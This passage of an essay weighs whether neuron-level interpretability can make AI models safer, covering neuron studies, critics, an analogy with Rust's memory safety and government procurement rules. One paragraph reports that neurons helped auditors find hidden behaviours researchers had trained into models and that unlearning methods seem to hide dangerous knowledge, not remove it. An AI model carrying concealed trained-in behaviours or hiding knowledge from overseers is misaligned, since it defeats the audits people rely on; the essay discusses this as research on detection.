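Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one tries to explain. Other work supports at least part of the hypothesis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as compact as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

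Anthropic published independent support in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 is active for questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

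So individual neurons do seem easier to read than researchers believed in 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of them. It's less clear how much this helps with a whole model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their predictions are to stay almost as good. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

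| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person who spent one second on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than three days for a single token. AI agents would have to do nearly all the reading, and someone would have to check their summaries. If 3 percent of those neurons had no explanation, that would be about 8,600 for every token, possibly including the ones that matter.

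The critics in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* mostly make this kind of point. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. The gap between that figure and Cammarata's 90 percent is smaller than it looks, because labeling a neuron does not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce a decision. Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch.

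*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some evidence on whether readable neurons are useful. It found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the job. Using them to steer a model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

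Finding a problem does not always make it fixable, though. Basu and colleagues also ran their medical test on Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model. Its answers identified only 65 of 144 dangerous cases. But when given one dangerous case and one harmless one, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations ranked the dangerous one higher 98 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the model represents the danger internally but fails to act on it.

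That 98 percent is probably too high. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. By my calculation, a classifier that recognized only who wrote the text would score about 83 percent. The attempts at correction don't have this problem. The best one fixed 19 of the 79 missed cases but introduced errors in 4 of the 65 correct ones. Adjusting the 20 sparse autoencoder features most closely linked to danger changed no answers.

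For this reason, reading neurons is more like finding bugs than like using a hardened C++ library. The library stops the program when a bad access occurs, even if no one understands the bug. A readable neuron can alert a person or a monitor that something may be wrong, but the person or monitor then has to act on it.

Companies have a strong incentive to prefer this option because it lets them keep their current models. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

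### How well the comparison with Rust holds up

The most serious objection to the comparison is that memory safety has an exact definition and safe behavior doesn't. Writing past the end of a buffer is a mistake in every program, so a compiler can reject it without knowing what the user wants. Whether deleting a file is a mistake depends on what the user asked for. Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry made a related point in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, that nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a car's vision system always recognizes one.

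This is true of safe behavior in general, but Rust doesn't guarantee that either. It prevents one class of bugs and would have left curl with most of its vulnerabilities. People could likewise choose a narrow property for AI, such as an office agent never sending customer records outside the company. Ordinary software around the agent can enforce much of that by blocking outside connections, without anyone understanding the neural network. It is harder to know which narrow properties are worth the effort. Microsoft counted its vulnerabilities and found that most were memory bugs. AI developers don't seem to have a comparable count of what causes serious failures, so they can't say how much harm any one guarantee would prevent.

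Performance is the next difference. Rust displaced C in new Android code partly because it was about as fast, whereas weight-sparse models are far from matching the performance of ordinary models. But most software moved to Java, Python and other slower languages long before Rust existed, because saving programmers' time was worth more than saving computer time. Some uses of AI could probably accept a weaker or more expensive model too. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start, rather than opaque models explained afterward, and she disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her case is strongest for data that already come as meaningful measurements, such as a defendant's age and number of arrests, where a short list of rules can do as well as a neural network. Nobody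 has found such a list for writing software or answering questions in plain English.

An Android team can add one Rust component and let it call the C++ around it. A trained network has no such components. Its abilities are spread over weights that developed together, so a developer can't take out the part that handles arithmetic and put in a verified one. Gao and colleagues have tried something a little like interoperability. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks, this changed which mark the ordinary model was likely to produce. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model doesn't replace the ordinary one.

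The difference is smaller for whole products. An AI product contains a lot of ordinary software, and a company can replace that software piece by piece, add a proof checker for the model's code or send some requests to an interpretable model. AI companies also train new models every few months, whereas a C library can stay in use for 30 years, so they have much less old material to carry over. They would mainly have to give up their training methods, chips and staff experience. But they can't count on old bugs becoming rarer, as happened in Android, because a newly trained network may have new faults, or old ones in a new form.

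Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so they could decide on a new design much as Google did for Android, without needing agreement from many contributors as Linux does. A government would also have only a few firms to persuade. But a company that paid 100 times as much for the same ability would lose its customers to the others, including the makers of open models abroad. Google took no such risk with Rust, which seems to have made its developers faster. An interpretable design with a small penalty would carry less risk, and Steerling is some reason to hope for one if its concepts can be made to control what the model does.

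### What governments ask of AI suppliers

Governments buy a lot of AI, and they already attach conditions. In the United States, the White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and make sure people can oversee it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. In December the budget office told agencies to write these requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Suppliers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model.

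These requirements cover documents and behavior, so a supplier can meet them with any kind of network, just as a company that wrote everything in C could sign the old software security form. Trump's order even tells officials to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable, although an outside expert would need them to examine the model's neurons.

The US government has also banned the Chinese company DeepSeek, and products built on its models, from civilian government systems, according to a CNBC report summarized in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. So the government is willing to refuse whole families of models, but it refused this one because of its origin rather than its design.

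European rules come closer to requiring interpretability. According to Basu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to notice anomalies and malfunctions. Under a 2025 draft by the US Food and Drug Administration, doctors should similarly be able to recognize when an AI device is wrong. Both apply to products for sale, not only to government purchases. The EU also offers public buyers voluntary model contract clauses that require a supplier to help explain how its system reached a particular decision.

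An explanation after the fact can satisfy such a clause, even if it doesn't describe what the network did. Basu and colleagues add that these rules assume that people who understand a model's error can correct it, an assumption their tests give reason to doubt.

No purchasing rule in the United States or the EU appears to favor an AI model because its design is interpretable or because someone has proved something about it. An agency that wanted to write such a rule would have trouble defining what qualifies. It could already require machine-checked proofs with certain kinds of code, because the technology exists and a proof either passes the checker or fails. If it required an interpretable language model, it would have very few to choose from and no agreed test of whether the labels on the model's internal parts were accurate.
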